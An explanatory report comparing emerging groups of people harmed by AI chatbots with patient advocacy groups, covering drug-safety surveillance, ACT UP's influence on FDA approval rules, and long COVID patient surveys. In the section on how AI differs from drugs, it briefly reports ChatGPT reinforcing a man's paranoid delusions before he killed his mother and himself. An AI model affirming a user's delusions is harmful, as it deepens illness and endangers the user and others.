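# How organized communities of people harmed by AI could shape safety evidence and regulation: lessons from patient groups

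## What patient groups do, and how regulators learn of harm

Patient groups are organizations of people with the same illness or injury, often with their families and carers. They give members advice and company, raise money, find volunteers for medical studies, and lobby governments and drug companies. Much of their influence today dates from the AIDS epidemic of the 1980s, when patients and their friends pressed the US government for faster research and earlier access to treatments. People who say that artificial intelligence harmed them, and relatives of people who died, have begun to organize in similar ways. Most of their complaints concern chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT. How much these newer groups can learn from patient groups depends on what patient groups have achieved and how closely chatbots resemble drugs, vaccines or implants.

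### Who belongs to a harmed-user community

A harmed-user community is a group that people set up because, they say, a product injured them or a family member. Members use it to support each other, gather evidence or seek change. The definition doesn't require proof that the product caused the injury, because that is often in dispute, and requiring proof would exclude every group at the stage when its reports are most useful.

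Some other bodies resemble patient groups. A professional charity may work for the same people, but paid staff run it, and most of them have never had the injury. A consumer lobby represents buyers in general and deals with prices and quality as much as safety. A company-run user panel is the least similar, because the company picks the members, asks the questions and keeps the answers. This makes the panel a poor place to raise something the company would rather not hear.

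Gentilini, Parvanova and colleagues (2026), in *Patient organizations involvement in healthcare*, use a similar definition. They count non-profit bodies that represent patients or carers and have affected people among their members or leaders, and they exclude consultations that companies or public institutions arrange. Patient organizations are a wider class than harmed-user communities, though. Many form around a disease for which no product is to blame, and their members usually want faster access to more medicine, whereas people with a faulty implant tend to want warnings and a recall. Both kinds of group are relevant to AI, where some users want restrictions on a product and others want to keep it.

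Such groups can have influence of three kinds:

- on research agendas: which questions scientists study, and which outcomes they measure;
- on surveillance: how soon regulators and manufacturers hear of injuries, and in what detail;
- on rules: what legislators and regulators require, permit or ban.

### How medicine learns of harm

A new drug first goes through clinical trials. Researchers randomly assign volunteers to the drug or to a comparison treatment, such as a dummy pill, and count the outcomes in each group. Because the assignment is random, a clear difference between the groups is probably due to the drug.

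Far fewer people take a drug in trials than after it goes on sale, so trials can miss rare harms. Suppose a drug causes liver failure in one user in 10,000, and 3,000 people take it during the trials. There is about a 74% chance that the trials find no cases. *Safety of Pandemic (H1N1) 2009 Monovalent Vaccines in Taiwan* gives the small size of trials as a reason to keep monitoring a vaccine after its release. It cites the 1976 swine flu vaccine, which carried an increased risk of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a disorder in which the immune system attacks the nerves.

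Post-market surveillance is the monitoring of a product after it goes on sale. It relies heavily on spontaneous reports, which are unprompted accounts of adverse events from users, doctors, lawyers or anyone else. An adverse event is a bad outcome that follows the use of a product, whether or not the product caused it. In the United States, the reports go to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines and medical devices. Doctors and patients report voluntarily, according to the FDA's *Drug Adverse Event Overview*, but a manufacturer that receives a report must normally pass it on. The FDA used to process about 6 million reports a year across seven databases, which it began to merge into one system in March 2026.

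Many of these reports are not much use on their own. One may list five drugs and three reactions without linking any drug to any reaction, and the FDA does not verify the reports in depth. The agency looks for safety signals, which are patterns in the reports that justify investigation but do not themselves prove cause. The FDA's *New Safety Information or Potential Signals of Serious Risks* lists new signals every quarter, with a warning that being listed does not mean a drug has the risk. The agency may then decide that there is no link, change the label, ask for more data, or suspend sales.

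A count of reports means little without a denominator, the number of people exposed to the product. In a hypothetical case, 100 people report a stroke within a month of starting a new drug. If 1,000 people took the drug, one user in ten has reported a stroke, and the drug should come off the market immediately. If 10 million took it, one user in 100,000 has reported a stroke.

But people who don't take the drug have strokes too. Suppose one person in 10,000 has a stroke each month. Coincidence would then produce 0.1 strokes among the 1,000 users, so 100 is a thousand times too many. Among the 10 million, it would produce 1,000 strokes, ten times the number of reports. Even then, the regulator can't tell from the 100 reports alone whether the drug is causing strokes, because many strokes are never reported. If doctors and patients report one stroke in ten, the 100 reports represent 1,000 strokes,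 which is what coincidence predicts. If they report one in fifty, there were 5,000 strokes, and the drug may have caused 4,000 of them.

The share of events that people report also changes. A television programme or a law firm's advertisement might raise it from one in fifty to one in five, and reports would go up tenfold with no change in the number of strokes. An increase caused by publicity, campaigning or litigation rather than by more harm is called stimulated reporting. The FDA says publicity is one of the things that affect whether people report an event, and it warns against using its data to estimate how often events occur.

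Regulators therefore compare the events they observe with the number they would expect anyway. *Demonstration of background rates of three conditions of interest*, a study from the Canadian province of Ontario, explains that further investigation of a vaccine may be worthwhile when observed cases of a disease exceed the number predicted from its ordinary rate. Coincidental illnesses are the biggest problem in mass campaigns. *The Expected Number of Background Disease Events during Mass Immunization in China* reports that 82 million people had received a pandemic flu vaccine by the end of February 2010. In a population that size, some people will fall seriously ill in the week after vaccination who would have fallen ill without it.

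An excess over the expected number still does not establish that the product caused the harm. People who take a heart drug already have heart disease, which may be what harmed them. Establishing the cause takes a controlled study, which compares users with similar people who did not use the product, or compares the same users at different times. The Taiwanese vaccine study took the second approach, using a self-controlled case series. This design includes only people who had the event, and tests whether it occurred more often in the weeks after vaccination than at other times in the same people's lives. Because each person is compared with themselves, stable differences between people, such as sex or inherited risk, do not bias the result.

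### What patients can add

In this system, patients mostly supply reports and others interpret them. In *The Construction of Lay Expertise* (1995), the sociologist Steven Epstein describes how AIDS activists in the United States got past that role. He uses "lay expertise" to mean the standing that people without scientific credentials gain once they have learned enough science for scientists to answer their arguments on the merits.

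One of Epstein's examples is Mark Harrington, who had studied German art and film and was writing film scripts when he joined the protest group ACT UP (the AIDS Coalition to Unleash Power). Harrington stayed up one night listing the words he would need to understand, and the list grew into a fifty-page glossary for the group's members. A virologist who heard Harrington's first talk to researchers told Epstein he would have punished a medical student for the same errors, but he later came to regard Harrington as an important contributor. Anthony Fauci, who directed the federal institute in charge of AIDS research, said that some of the activists had no idea what they were talking about and some were more brilliant than some of the scientists.

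Epstein identifies three tactics besides learning the language. The activists established themselves as the voice of patients, which gave them leverage that reading could not. Researchers needed volunteers who would enrol and follow instructions, and the activists could influence whether they did. The activists also combined moral arguments with technical ones, arguing that opening trials to a wider range of people was both fairer and better science. Finally, they took sides in existing disputes among scientists, which brought them allies with credentials.

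The activists' claim to speak for patients was also their weakest point. The leading activists were mostly white, middle-class, well-educated men, and one activist told Epstein that she had represented activists, never people with AIDS. As the leaders became experts, a gap opened between the movement's "lay expert" and "lay lay" members.

Stubblefield (2026), in *HIV/AIDS Treatment Regulation*, uses "expertise" more loosely, to include the activists' experience of the disease. Krick (2025), in *Professional Expertise, Scientific Knowledge, Citizens’ Insights and Non-Knowledge*, asks when claims based on experience deserve trust. It helps to distinguish experience from acquired science. Someone who took a drug can say what happened afterwards, in what order, and how it affected their working day, often better than their doctor can. But they have no special knowledge of how many others had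 the same problem, or whether it would have happened without the drug.

Gentilini and colleagues reviewed 61 articles on patient organizations in Europe and North America and found the groups active at nearly every stage of a medicine's life. They help design trials, recruit participants, and give evidence to the bodies that decide which drugs a health system will pay for. At the European Medicines Agency, they hold full voting seats on the committee for rare-disease drugs. Canadian reviewers valued patients' submissions that contained information unavailable elsewhere, such as which side effects people would accept for which benefits, and thought less of emotional appeals.

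There is much less evidence that any of this changes decisions. In one British study of drugs for very rare diseases, only about half of the groups' points appeared explicitly in the final decision documents, and the overall impact is largely unclear, according to the review. Of the 61 articles in the review, 39 concern relations with the drug industry, especially its funding. The review contains little evidence on safety monitoring. Its most detailed example is a Dutch thyroid patients' organization that told its members about side effects through its newsletter, magazine and website, so the information went to patients rather than coming from them. The review also excluded studies in which a patient group only co-authored or advised, so it probably misses some of what groups contribute to research.

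### How AI systems differ from drugs

Most chatbots go through no equivalent of the approval trial. The FDA's interest in mental-health software depends on what the maker intends it for. The FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025) defines the devices under discussion as products intended to diagnose, treat or prevent a psychiatric condition. According to the FDA (2025), the committee's chair told the same meeting that it would not focus on broadly available AI tools. A general chatbot therefore falls outside that scope, even if people consult it about their depression. So do many products closer to therapy. Becker's Behavioral Health's *FDA panel reviews AI tools for mental health use* notes that companies market many of them as wellness apps, and that the FDA had not yet authorized any AI device for mental health.

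AI companies test their models before release, but they mostly choose the tests and judge the results themselves. Legislators have started to act on this. The California, New York and Illinois laws surveyed in the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) centre on transparency, safety plans and incident reporting. A US Senate bill would go further and let the federal government block unsafe models, but it was still a draft when Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) reported on it in September. Users therefore often encounter a new model before anyone has run a controlled study of how it affects people, and their complaints matter more as evidence of harm than patients' complaints do in medicine.

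Unlike a tablet, an AI product also changes while people are using it, so two people who used ChatGPT a month apart may have used different models under the same name. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025) opens its case for collecting users' reports with a change that OpenAI made in April 2025 and withdrew about a week later. The company has also moved sensitive conversations from one model to another partway through. A report that gives no date or model version may therefore be hard to connect to a particular system, and a careful study can take longer than the model stays on the market. *Advancing Trustworthy AI in Healthcare Through Meta-Research* (2026) warns against stretching the comparison with drugs, because AI systems change over time and depend on their setting. It adds that researchers can still measure an AI system's effects without knowing how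 it works inside, as they do with drugs. That seems right, provided they know which system they are measuring.

Drug use is recorded in prescriptions, pharmacy sales and hospital files, most of them outside the manufacturer's hands. For a chatbot, the company holds the conversation logs and the exact number of users, and outsiders see only what it chooses to publish. In October 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* estimated that 0.07% of users active in a given week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania (losing touch with reality, or a dangerously elevated mood), and that 0.15% had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. To estimate how often chatbots respond badly to suicidal users, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) had to combine those percentages with web-traffic shares and published user totals in *A Pragmatic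 Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*.

The denominator problem also applies here. Mengesha and colleagues put weekly users at about 850 million in December 2025, so 0.07% is roughly 600,000 people a week. OpenAI correctly points out that mental distress exists in every society, so a product this popular will have many distressed users whatever it does. Some of the 600,000 were ill before they opened the program, some may have turned to it because they were ill, and some may have become worse through using it. The published percentages cannot distinguish these cases because they come without a comparison group.

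Chatbot users can often keep the full text of their conversations, a kind of record that patients rarely have. It is a far better record of what the product did than anyone's memory of a course of tablets, but it does not show what would have happened without the chatbot.

Finally, some people harmed by a product never used it, so even a complete count of users would miss them. For example, in August 2025 a 56-year-old man killed his mother and himself after ChatGPT had reinforced his paranoid delusions, according to a Wall Street Journal story that Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) summarizes.

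*What Comes After Harm?* (Xiao, Zou and colleagues, 2025) defines AI harm as a setback to the interests of a person or group caused by the design, deployment or use of an AI system. This covers job applicants rejected by a faulty hiring program and people arrested after a false face-recognition match. The comparison with patient groups needs only people who died or suffered injury, mental illness or another serious loss through a chatbot, whether they or someone near them used it, and the families of those who died. Users who depended on a particular model and lost it when the company withdrew it can also claim to belong, since withdrawal is a decision about deployment. As with drugs, belonging to a group that says it was harmed does not prove that the product caused the harm.

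People in this position rarely get much from the companies or the courts. Xiao and colleagues used a language model to classify what followed 1,060 publicly documented AI incidents. They found some acknowledgment of the harm in 54%, some form of remedy in 15% and compensation in 6%. Their data come largely from news coverage, which misses private settlements, so the true shares may be somewhat higher.

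## AIDS activists and the testing of HIV drugs

By 1988 the FDA had approved only one drug, AZT, against HIV, the virus that causes AIDS. AZT delayed death but did not prevent it, and many patients could not tolerate the side effects. People lived for about three years on average after an AIDS diagnosis, while a new drug took about ten years to win approval, according to WETA's *In 1988, ACT UP Demonstrators Occupied the FDA Headquarters to Demand Action* (2025). ACT UP, founded in New York in 1987, blamed the FDA for much of the wait. On 11 October 1988 it held its first national protest, at the agency's headquarters in Maryland. The crowd numbered more than 1,000 according to WETA, and about 1,500 according to the ACT UP Oral History Project's *Seize Control of the FDA*. Some protesters lay on the steps under cardboard tombstones, one of which read "I got the placebo". Police arrested nearly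 175 people.

The organizers had given demonstrators a handbook of more than forty pages on how drug approval worked, so that any of them could tell a reporter what ACT UP wanted changed. Within a week of the protest, the FDA announced a faster route for drugs against life-threatening diseases, though it had almost certainly begun writing the rule earlier. Levi (1991), in *Unproven AIDS Therapies*, attributes the rule partly to pressure from patients and the drug industry and partly to a White House task force on deregulation, chaired by Vice President George Bush.

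### From protest to committee seats

ACT UP's written proposals probably did more than the protest to change how researchers tested drugs. At the international AIDS conference in Montreal in June 1989, the group's members handed out a detailed critique of the federal research programme. ACT UP's *A National AIDS Treatment Research Agenda* (1989) set out twelve principles for testing drugs. The first was that people with AIDS and their advocates should help design the trials and have full votes on every committee that ran them.

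The activists' main target was the AIDS Clinical Trials Group (ACTG), the network of research hospitals through which the government tested AIDS drugs. Several activists turned up uninvited at its meeting in November 1989. By July 1990 Anthony Fauci, whose institute paid for the network, had promised them places on all its committees. *Clinical Research and Drug Regulation*, a chapter from a National Research Council report on AIDS, reports that a new Community Constituency Group, which grew to 24 members, then received two seats on the ACTG's executive committee and places on each core committee. Every trial site also had to set up a local advisory board. Susan Ellenberg, a government statistician who saw merit in the activists' ideas, started a working group where activists could argue about trial design with statisticians.

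### What the activists wanted changed in trials

The activists knew how patients behaved in trials, which the researchers often didn't. People with AIDS mostly enrolled to get treatment. If they suspected they were on a placebo, they found drugs elsewhere, and many secretly took alternative remedies that the trial's rules prohibited. A trial designed to compare a drug with a placebo could therefore be comparing two groups on unknown mixtures of drugs.

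Activists also objected to how trials selected participants. ACT UP estimated that about 7,000 Americans were enrolled, less than 0.5% of those infected. Trials largely left out women, drug users, prisoners and poor people. ACT UP also estimated that half of people with AIDS could not tolerate AZT. Yet most trials of antiviral drugs tested AZT or compared another drug with it, which excluded the patients who most needed an alternative. Some trials also denied participants preventive treatment for *Pneumocystis* pneumonia, a common cause of death among people with AIDS, even though private doctors already gave it routinely.

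ACT UP pointed out that results from such a narrow group might not apply to everyone who would eventually take the drugs. Researchers used narrow criteria because a patient with late-stage AIDS might take ten or more medicines, which makes it hard to tell which one caused a new symptom.

The argument against placebos was weaker. ACT UP called placebo trials "a medically-sanctioned form of Russian roulette" and said that they were slow and gave muddled results. It wanted researchers to compare a new drug with the standard treatment or, if there was none, with another new drug. But the trial that established AZT used a placebo, and researchers stopped it early, in September 1986, because significantly more of the patients on AZT were surviving. If a trial compares two unproven drugs and patients do equally well on both, it may not show whether both drugs work or neither does. ACT UP's objection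 was stronger when a trial would have withheld a proven treatment.

Some groups also ran their own studies, with mixed results. A network of San Francisco doctors tested three doses of inhaled pentamidine for preventing *Pneumocystis* pneumonia, and the FDA licensed the treatment based on that trial. Project Inform, a San Francisco advocacy group, tested a plant extract known as compound Q without oversight from the FDA or an ethics board. It argued that patients were already taking the extract on their own. Two participants fell into comas and died. The FDA halted the study but later let the group resume with an ethics board in place.

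### Parallel track

A new drug normally goes through three phases of trials. Phase I looks for a safe dose in a small group. Phase II tests whether the drug works in several hundred patients, and phase III continues the test in thousands. Before approval, patients outside the trials can rarely get the drug. ACT UP's Treatment and Data Committee proposed a second route, the parallel track, which would work like this:

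1. Phase I finds a tolerably safe dose and some early sign that the drug works.
2. Researchers begin the controlled trials.
3. Meanwhile, the company supplies the drug through ordinary doctors to patients who have no good alternative and can't join a trial, for example because they are too ill or live too far away.
4. The doctors report side effects, and the controlled trials establish whether the drug works.

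Fauci objected at first because he thought few patients would accept a random chance of getting something else if they could get the drug from their doctor. The activists persuaded him that this would not happen if the parallel track took only people who could not enter a trial. The parallel track might even help the trials, because it would give patients who wanted only the drug an alternative to joining a trial and ignoring its rules. Fauci endorsed the idea in June 1989 without warning the FDA, his own superior or the doctors who ran his trials.

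The first drug provided this way was ddI, which works similarly to AZT. In late July 1989 activists, community doctors, the FDA and the manufacturer, Bristol-Myers, met in New York and agreed that people with no other options should have it. The programme began that September. About 26,000 people eventually received ddI through it, according to *IOM 25th Anniversary Lecture* (1994) by David Kessler, then the FDA's commissioner.

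The controlled trials needed 2,600 patients but struggled to enrol them at first. By late November the free programme was booming, and some researchers blamed it for the trials' slow enrolment. Bristol-Myers replied that people in the programme did not qualify for the trials or could not get to one. Levi could not determine who was right, because nobody had arranged an independent evaluation. *Clinical Research and Drug Regulation* points out that the trials had especially strict entry rules and started after the free programme, so they might have filled slowly anyway.

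Bristol-Myers paid for the free ddI. In return it gained goodwill and a chance to familiarize doctors with an unlicensed drug, something the rules normally forbade. Patients still had to pay for laboratory tests and doctors' visits, which kept most poor people out. Kessler said that when d4T, another drug of the same type, became available before approval, 85% of the people who received it were white.

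### Accelerated approval and surrogate endpoints

Drugs provided through parallel track are still unapproved, whereas accelerated approval allows a company to sell a drug before anyone has shown that it helps patients live longer or stay well. The company shows instead that the drug improves a surrogate endpoint, a laboratory measurement or physical sign that stands in for the outcome patients care about. Blood pressure is a well-established surrogate endpoint because drugs that lower it have prevented strokes. For HIV, researchers counted CD4 cells, the immune cells that the virus destroys.

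The company must first show in a trial that the drug affects a surrogate that is "reasonably likely" to predict a real benefit. The FDA then approves the drug on condition that the company completes confirmatory trials. These must show the real benefit, such as longer survival or slower progression of the disease. Kessler insisted that they meet the same standard as trials of any other drug. If they fail to show the benefit to that standard, the FDA can withdraw the approval.

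The FDA tried this on ddI before it had written the regulations. Bristol-Myers applied for approval in April 1991 with uncontrolled studies of 170 adults and 98 children. The FDA also looked at CD4 counts from a controlled trial that was still running, in which long-term AZT users either stayed on AZT or switched to ddI. After eight weeks, counts had risen by about 15 cells per cubic millimetre of blood in patients who switched and had continued to fall in the others, according to Harrington (1996). Mark Harrington, who had compiled ACT UP's glossary, was unimpressed by the rise. The FDA approved ddI in October 1991. Six months later the company presented evidence that patients who switched really did better, and in December 1992 the agency issued its final regulations.

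Surrogates can also mislead. Doctors knew that people with irregular heartbeats were more likely to die after a heart attack, so they expected drugs that suppressed the irregular beats to save lives. In a large trial, the drugs suppressed the beats but increased deaths. A surrogate can miss a real benefit too. Gamma interferon reduced life-threatening infections in children with a rare immune disorder, but it did not change the laboratory test results that researchers expected it to improve. Had the researchers relied on those tests, they would have abandoned a useful drug.

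### Who deserves the credit

In October 2018, Kessler and several of the protesters met at Johns Hopkins University for the thirtieth anniversary of the FDA demonstration. A writer for POZ, a magazine for people with HIV, took Kessler to be suggesting that the FDA would have approved life-saving drugs in due time with or without the activists. Peter Staley, who had climbed the front of the building in 1988 to hang ACT UP's banner, was annoyed. He told the magazine that Kessler had left the activists out of his account of accelerated approval, had arrived at the FDA after many of the reforms, and had not mentioned parallel track, which ACT UP designed.

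Staley is right about parallel track. Levi, who interviewed the participants soon after the events, traces the idea to the activists. The activists were also lucky that Fauci and Frank Young, Kessler's predecessor at the FDA, were competing for their approval, that the White House wanted lighter regulation, and that Bristol-Myers was unusually willing to cooperate. Ellen Cooper, the FDA official in charge of antiviral drugs, maintained that the existing rules already allowed early release.

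The origins of accelerated approval are more mixed. Gonsalves (2023), himself one of the activists, credits them with it in *Patient Rights Groups Are Learning the Wrong Lessons From ACT UP*. But Harrington, in *Before the Discovery of HAART*, calls Kessler its intellectual father. The network of San Francisco doctors that had tested pentamidine had already petitioned the FDA to release ddI and another drug, ddC, based on their short-term effects on laboratory markers. In his 1994 lecture, Kessler described the changes as a response to the epidemic and to what patients had told the agency. It seems unlikely that the FDA would have moved as fast without ACT UP, though this cannot be tested. Grossman, in *FDA and the Rise of the Empowered Patient*, concludes that patients have far more influence at the FDA than they had four decades earlier, but that it is still unclear how much they change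 its decisions.

### ddC and the demand for answers

In 1989 ACT UP listed ddC among six drugs that it said doctors should be able to offer immediately. The drug's manufacturer, Hoffmann-La Roche, refused for years to put it on the parallel track, so thousands of people bought it underground. When the FDA tested the underground pills, some contained no ddC and others contained ten times the recommended dose, enough to cause permanent nerve damage.

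An FDA advisory panel considered ddC in April 1992. By Harrington's account, twice as many patients in the only solid trial had died in the first year on ddC alone as on AZT. The case for approval depended on small studies in which ddC combined with AZT seemed to improve CD4 counts more than AZT alone. Harrington sat on the panel as a community representative and voted yes. He later wrote that he did so because patients desperately needed new treatments, not because ddC looked effective. The closely divided panel recommended a narrow approval, the FDA approved ddC for use with AZT, and Roche promised follow-up studies.

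ACTG 155, a federal trial that reported in 1993, compared AZT, ddC and the two together in people who had already been taking AZT. According to Harrington, the combination worked no better than either drug alone and appeared to be 50% more toxic. Many participants probably had AZT-resistant virus by then, so the trial did not show what the combination would do for someone starting both drugs at once. Roche had promised studies that might have helped answer that, but POZ's *TAG, ACT UP in Hot Fax War* reported in 1994 that the company had not carried them out after tens of millions of dollars in sales. Staley wrote in POZ the next year that nobody knew whether ddC worked.

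By then Staley, Harrington and Gregg Gonsalves belonged to the Treatment Action Group (TAG), an offshoot of ACT UP. They had concluded that quick approval was leaving patients with expensive, toxic drugs and no good way to choose among them. Roche wanted accelerated approval for its next HIV drug, saquinavir, one of a promising new class called protease inhibitors. It had tested saquinavir combinations in a 24-week trial of 302 people.

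In June 1994, Treatment Action Group (TAG) and three other AIDS organizations asked FDA commissioner David Kessler not to invite Roche's application for saquinavir yet. TAG's *Letter to David Kessler, US FDA* (1994) argues that nobody had checked whether changes in CD4 counts or virus levels predicted benefit for protease inhibitors, the class of drug that includes saquinavir. It also warns that if the FDA approved saquinavir, researchers would feel ethically bound to compare later protease inhibitors with it, even though nobody knew whether it worked. Roche had also already broken its promise on ddC. Kessler recalled that a few years earlier activists had been scaling the walls of his building to demand faster access.

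TAG proposed a "large, simple trial" instead. Patients would receive either a placebo or one of two doses of saquinavir, and could take any other approved HIV drug. The sickest patients, and those for whom the standard drugs had failed, would get saquinavir outside the trial. ACT UP had denounced placebos five years earlier, but this design didn't require anyone to give up an existing treatment.

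TAG first estimated that the trial would need 18,000 people. Staley explained that earlier trials had been too small to detect a drug less than 50% better than AZT. A trial needs more patients to detect a smaller benefit. If 20% of patients on existing treatment die within a year, a trial needs about 200 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a drug that cuts deaths to 10%. It needs about 900 in each group if the drug cuts deaths only to 15%.

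Other activists were furious. Martin Delaney, founder of Project Inform, wanted protease inhibitors approved as fast as possible, even if nobody yet knew how well they worked. Jeff Getty of ACT UP's Golden Gate chapter said he had a space in his medicine cabinet that he had expected a protease inhibitor to fill by November. An anonymous circular called TAG's members a "genocidal, patriarchal elite".

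A better argument for early approval than the circular's was that it made drugs easier to get for patients with few other options. TAG said that its members spoke for the many patients without a specialist doctor or the latest newsletter, who needed clear evidence because they could not work out a treatment plan for themselves. Those patients also had the most trouble getting unapproved drugs. Activists from the rural South told Kessler that the nearest doctor willing to prescribe an experimental therapy was a day's journey away, and that accelerated approval was improving access there. Insurers, too, were reluctant to pay for experimental drugs. Even with free access before approval, these patients might not have been able to get the drugs.

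TAG may not have caused the delay. Staley wrote that the FDA had already told Roche it was applying too soon. POZ reported that by February 1995 TAG, Project Inform and ACT UP's treatment committee had made peace and signed a joint petition for access to saquinavir. TAG listed its conditions for supporting a protease inhibitor in *Position Paper on Accelerated Approval for Invirase Brand Saquinavir* (Harrington, 1995). They included an access programme and well-controlled trials under way that were likely to show whether the drug prolonged life. TAG judged that saquinavir now substantially met its conditions. The FDA granted accelerated approval at the end of 1995.

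Harrington says Roche doubled one of its main trials, from 1,500 patients to 3,000, in response to TAG's demands. Another company, Abbott, let patients in its trial of ritonavir take any of the older drugs alongside ritonavir or a placebo, as TAG had suggested. In February 1996 Abbott announced that ritonavir had halved the risk of death over six months in people with advanced AIDS. A few months later Roche reported that saquinavir, though weaker, also prolonged survival when combined with an older drug. Harrington led the campaign, so he is not a neutral judge of its effect, but he concedes that TAG rushed to the FDA without consulting other activists.

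These results gave both camps some support. The protease inhibitors were well worth having early, as Delaney had believed. Yet patients knew that ritonavir saved lives because Abbott had counted deaths in a controlled trial. The effect was also large enough to detect with fewer than 18,000 people, which supports the critics who had told the FDA that smaller studies would be enough to show that a good drug worked.

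### Whether lobbying moves research money

The AIDS movement also wanted more research. WETA reports that the federal AIDS research budget tripled to over $1 billion after the 1988 protest, and that groups for other diseases began to complain about a powerful AIDS lobby. Many of them started lobbying too.

In *Disease Politics and Medical Research Funding* (2012), the sociologist Rachel Kahn Best studied lobbying and federal research funding for 53 diseases from 1989 to 2007. For every $1,000 that advocates spent on lobbying, a disease received on average $25,000 more in federal research money the following year, according to The Dish's *The Disease Lobbies* (2013). The data cannot show whether the lobbying caused the increase, because a scientific breakthrough, for instance, might attract both lobbyists and grants.

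Best also found that lobbying changed how funders compared diseases. Politicians had tended to see researchers as the beneficiaries of research grants, but came to see patients that way, according to The Society Pages' summary of the study. It then made sense to ask whether each group of patients was getting its fair share. AIDS received far more than other diseases, so almost any other group could complain that it was underfunded in "dollars per death", a measure that politicians liked because it seemed simple and rational, according to Mic's *Want National Institutes Of Health Research Funding?*. But the measure gives no weight to a disease that disables people for decades without killing them, and it ignores whether scientists have any promising ideas to spend the money on.

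Presenting patients as blameless victims may have reduced funding for diseases that people associate with the patient's own behaviour, such as liver cancer.

*Can Private Money Buy Public Science?*, a study of rare diseases, suggests a smaller effect overall. It examined lobbying for grants from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research. According to NYU Stern, the business school that publicized the study, lobbying and the instructions it prompted from Congress accounted for roughly 3% to 15% of the agency's new spending on rare diseases. Lobbying won more political support when it coincided with scientific advances or rising deaths, so advocates seem to do best when they can cite new developments.

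### How many accelerated approvals held up

Accelerated approval has since spread well beyond HIV, to Duchenne muscular dystrophy drugs such as eteplirsen and Elevidys and, above all, to cancer drugs. *Predictors of withdrawal of anticancer drug indications granted accelerated approval* (2025) followed all 167 cancer uses that the FDA approved this way between 1992 and 2022. By August 2024, 102 of them (61%) had full approval, companies or the FDA had withdrawn 31 (19%), and 34 (20%) were still unresolved. Nearly a quarter of the resolved cases had ended in withdrawal. Half of the withdrawals took more than 3.8 years, and doctors could prescribe the drugs for those uses in the meantime.

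Some companies are still late with their trials, as Roche was. *Comparison of the conditional approvals for anticancer drugs supported by single-arm trials* (2026) found that 18 of 67 cancer drugs awaiting confirmation in the United States had passed their deadline. *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* (2025) found that drugs took a median of 2.15 years to reach full approval when the confirmatory trial showed longer survival, and 3.70 years when it did not. Some drugs therefore won full approval even though the confirmatory trial had not shown that patients lived longer.

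Approving drugs faster means some approvals will turn out to be wrong, so a later withdrawal does not necessarily mean the system failed. Cases that are never resolved are harder to defend, because patients take the risk without anyone learning whether the drug works.

Gonsalves thinks that newer patient groups quote ACT UP's early demand to get "drugs into bodies" but leave out its later fight for proof that the drugs worked. He calls it one of the great regrets of his life that opponents of regulation took up ACT UP's slogan about the FDA killing patients. His main practical argument is that marketing approval is the only reward the FDA can offer a company for finishing its trials, so the incentive disappears once the company has approval, as happened with ddC. He would bring back large parallel-track programmes, which give patients the drug while the company still has to earn its approval.

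Gonsalves's main target in 2023 was the Promising Pathways Act. The bill would have let companies sell drugs without even the surrogate evidence that accelerated approval requires, and given them up to eight years to supply data. He says powerful patient groups were pushing for it. The National Organization for Rare Disorders, which represents patients who have some of the fewest treatments, opposed the bill, arguing that it would expose them to unsafe and ineffective medicines.

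## Long COVID patients who surveyed themselves

In spring 2020, the public heard that most people infected with COVID-19 recovered within two weeks. People with lasting symptoms first had to convince doctors that they were still ill, whereas AIDS activists had argued over the treatment of a disease that doctors already recognized.

On 13 April 2020 the New York Times published an article by Fiona Lowenstein about slow recoveries from COVID-19. It brought thousands of people to an online support group run by Lowenstein's organization, Body Politic, a small media company in New York. Members compared symptoms on Slack, a messaging service, and soon shared more information than anyone could follow. Gina Assaf, a member, started a survey to organize it. Four others joined Assaf to analyse the answers, and the team became the Patient-Led Research Collaborative. The founders give their own account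 in *Patient-Led Research Collaborative* (McCorkell, Assaf and colleagues, 2021).

The illness had no name when Elisa Perego, an archaeologist from Lombardy, used the hashtag #LongCovid on Twitter in late May 2020. About two months later, a group of doctors who were ill themselves used the term in a blog post for the British Medical Journal, according to *NeuroCOVID-19*. Callard and Perego (2021), in *How and why patients made Long Covid*, say Long Covid has a strong claim to be the first illness created by patients finding one another on Twitter.

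The shared name "long COVID" helped patients find each other and gave officials something to respond to. But it covered different conditions, including organ damage, post-viral illness and the return of dormant viruses, which later made treatments harder to test.

### The two surveys

The first survey ran from 21 April to 2 May 2020 and drew 640 responses. The team published its report on 11 May, nine days after starting the analysis. Respondents described symptoms that came and went and affected the brain, heart and gut as well as the lungs. Nearly half had not been tested for the virus, at a time when tests were hard to get.

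The second survey, in autumn 2020, was much larger. Davis, Assaf and colleagues (2021), in *Characterizing long COVID in an international cohort*, recruited people through support groups, email and social media, in nine languages. They drew up a list of 203 symptoms from published research and patients' conversations with each other. The survey had 257 questions and took a median of 69 minutes, so respondents could save their answers and return after a rest. Of 7,285 people who started, 4,918 finished. The team then removed duplicates, people who had fallen ill after May 2020 and people whose symptoms had lasted 28 days or less. That left 3,762 respondents in 56 countries.

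Respondents had experienced an average of 56 of the symptoms. About 85% reported brain fog or other trouble with thinking, and 89% reported post-exertional malaise, meaning their symptoms worsened after physical or mental effort, usually for a few days. About 45% had cut their working hours, and another 22% were not working because of the illness. Only 8% had been in hospital, so studies of hospital patients would have missed most of them.

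The team worked unpaid. A research grant held by Athena Akrami, a member at University College London, covered web hosting and the publication fee.

### What a survey of volunteers can show

When they took the survey, 93% of respondents still had symptoms. This figure is almost no use for estimating how many infected people stay ill. Suppose that 100,000 people catch the virus and 5,000 are still ill six months later. If 1,000 of those 5,000 fill in a survey, along with 75 people who have recovered, 93% of respondents will be ill. If 20,000 are still ill and the same 1,075 people respond, the figure is also 93%.

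A self-selected sample, whose members chose to take part, often because they were harmed, may not represent everyone affected. The same is true of the collected cases of people with chatbot-linked delusions. Davis and colleagues acknowledge this problem and warn against extending their survey results to everyone with long COVID. Their respondents were 79% women and 85% white, and 92% answered in English. The patients reply that they translated the survey, worked with other groups to spread it, and want to do more. More outreach would help with language and race, but people who had recovered would still have little reason to spend an hour on the questions.

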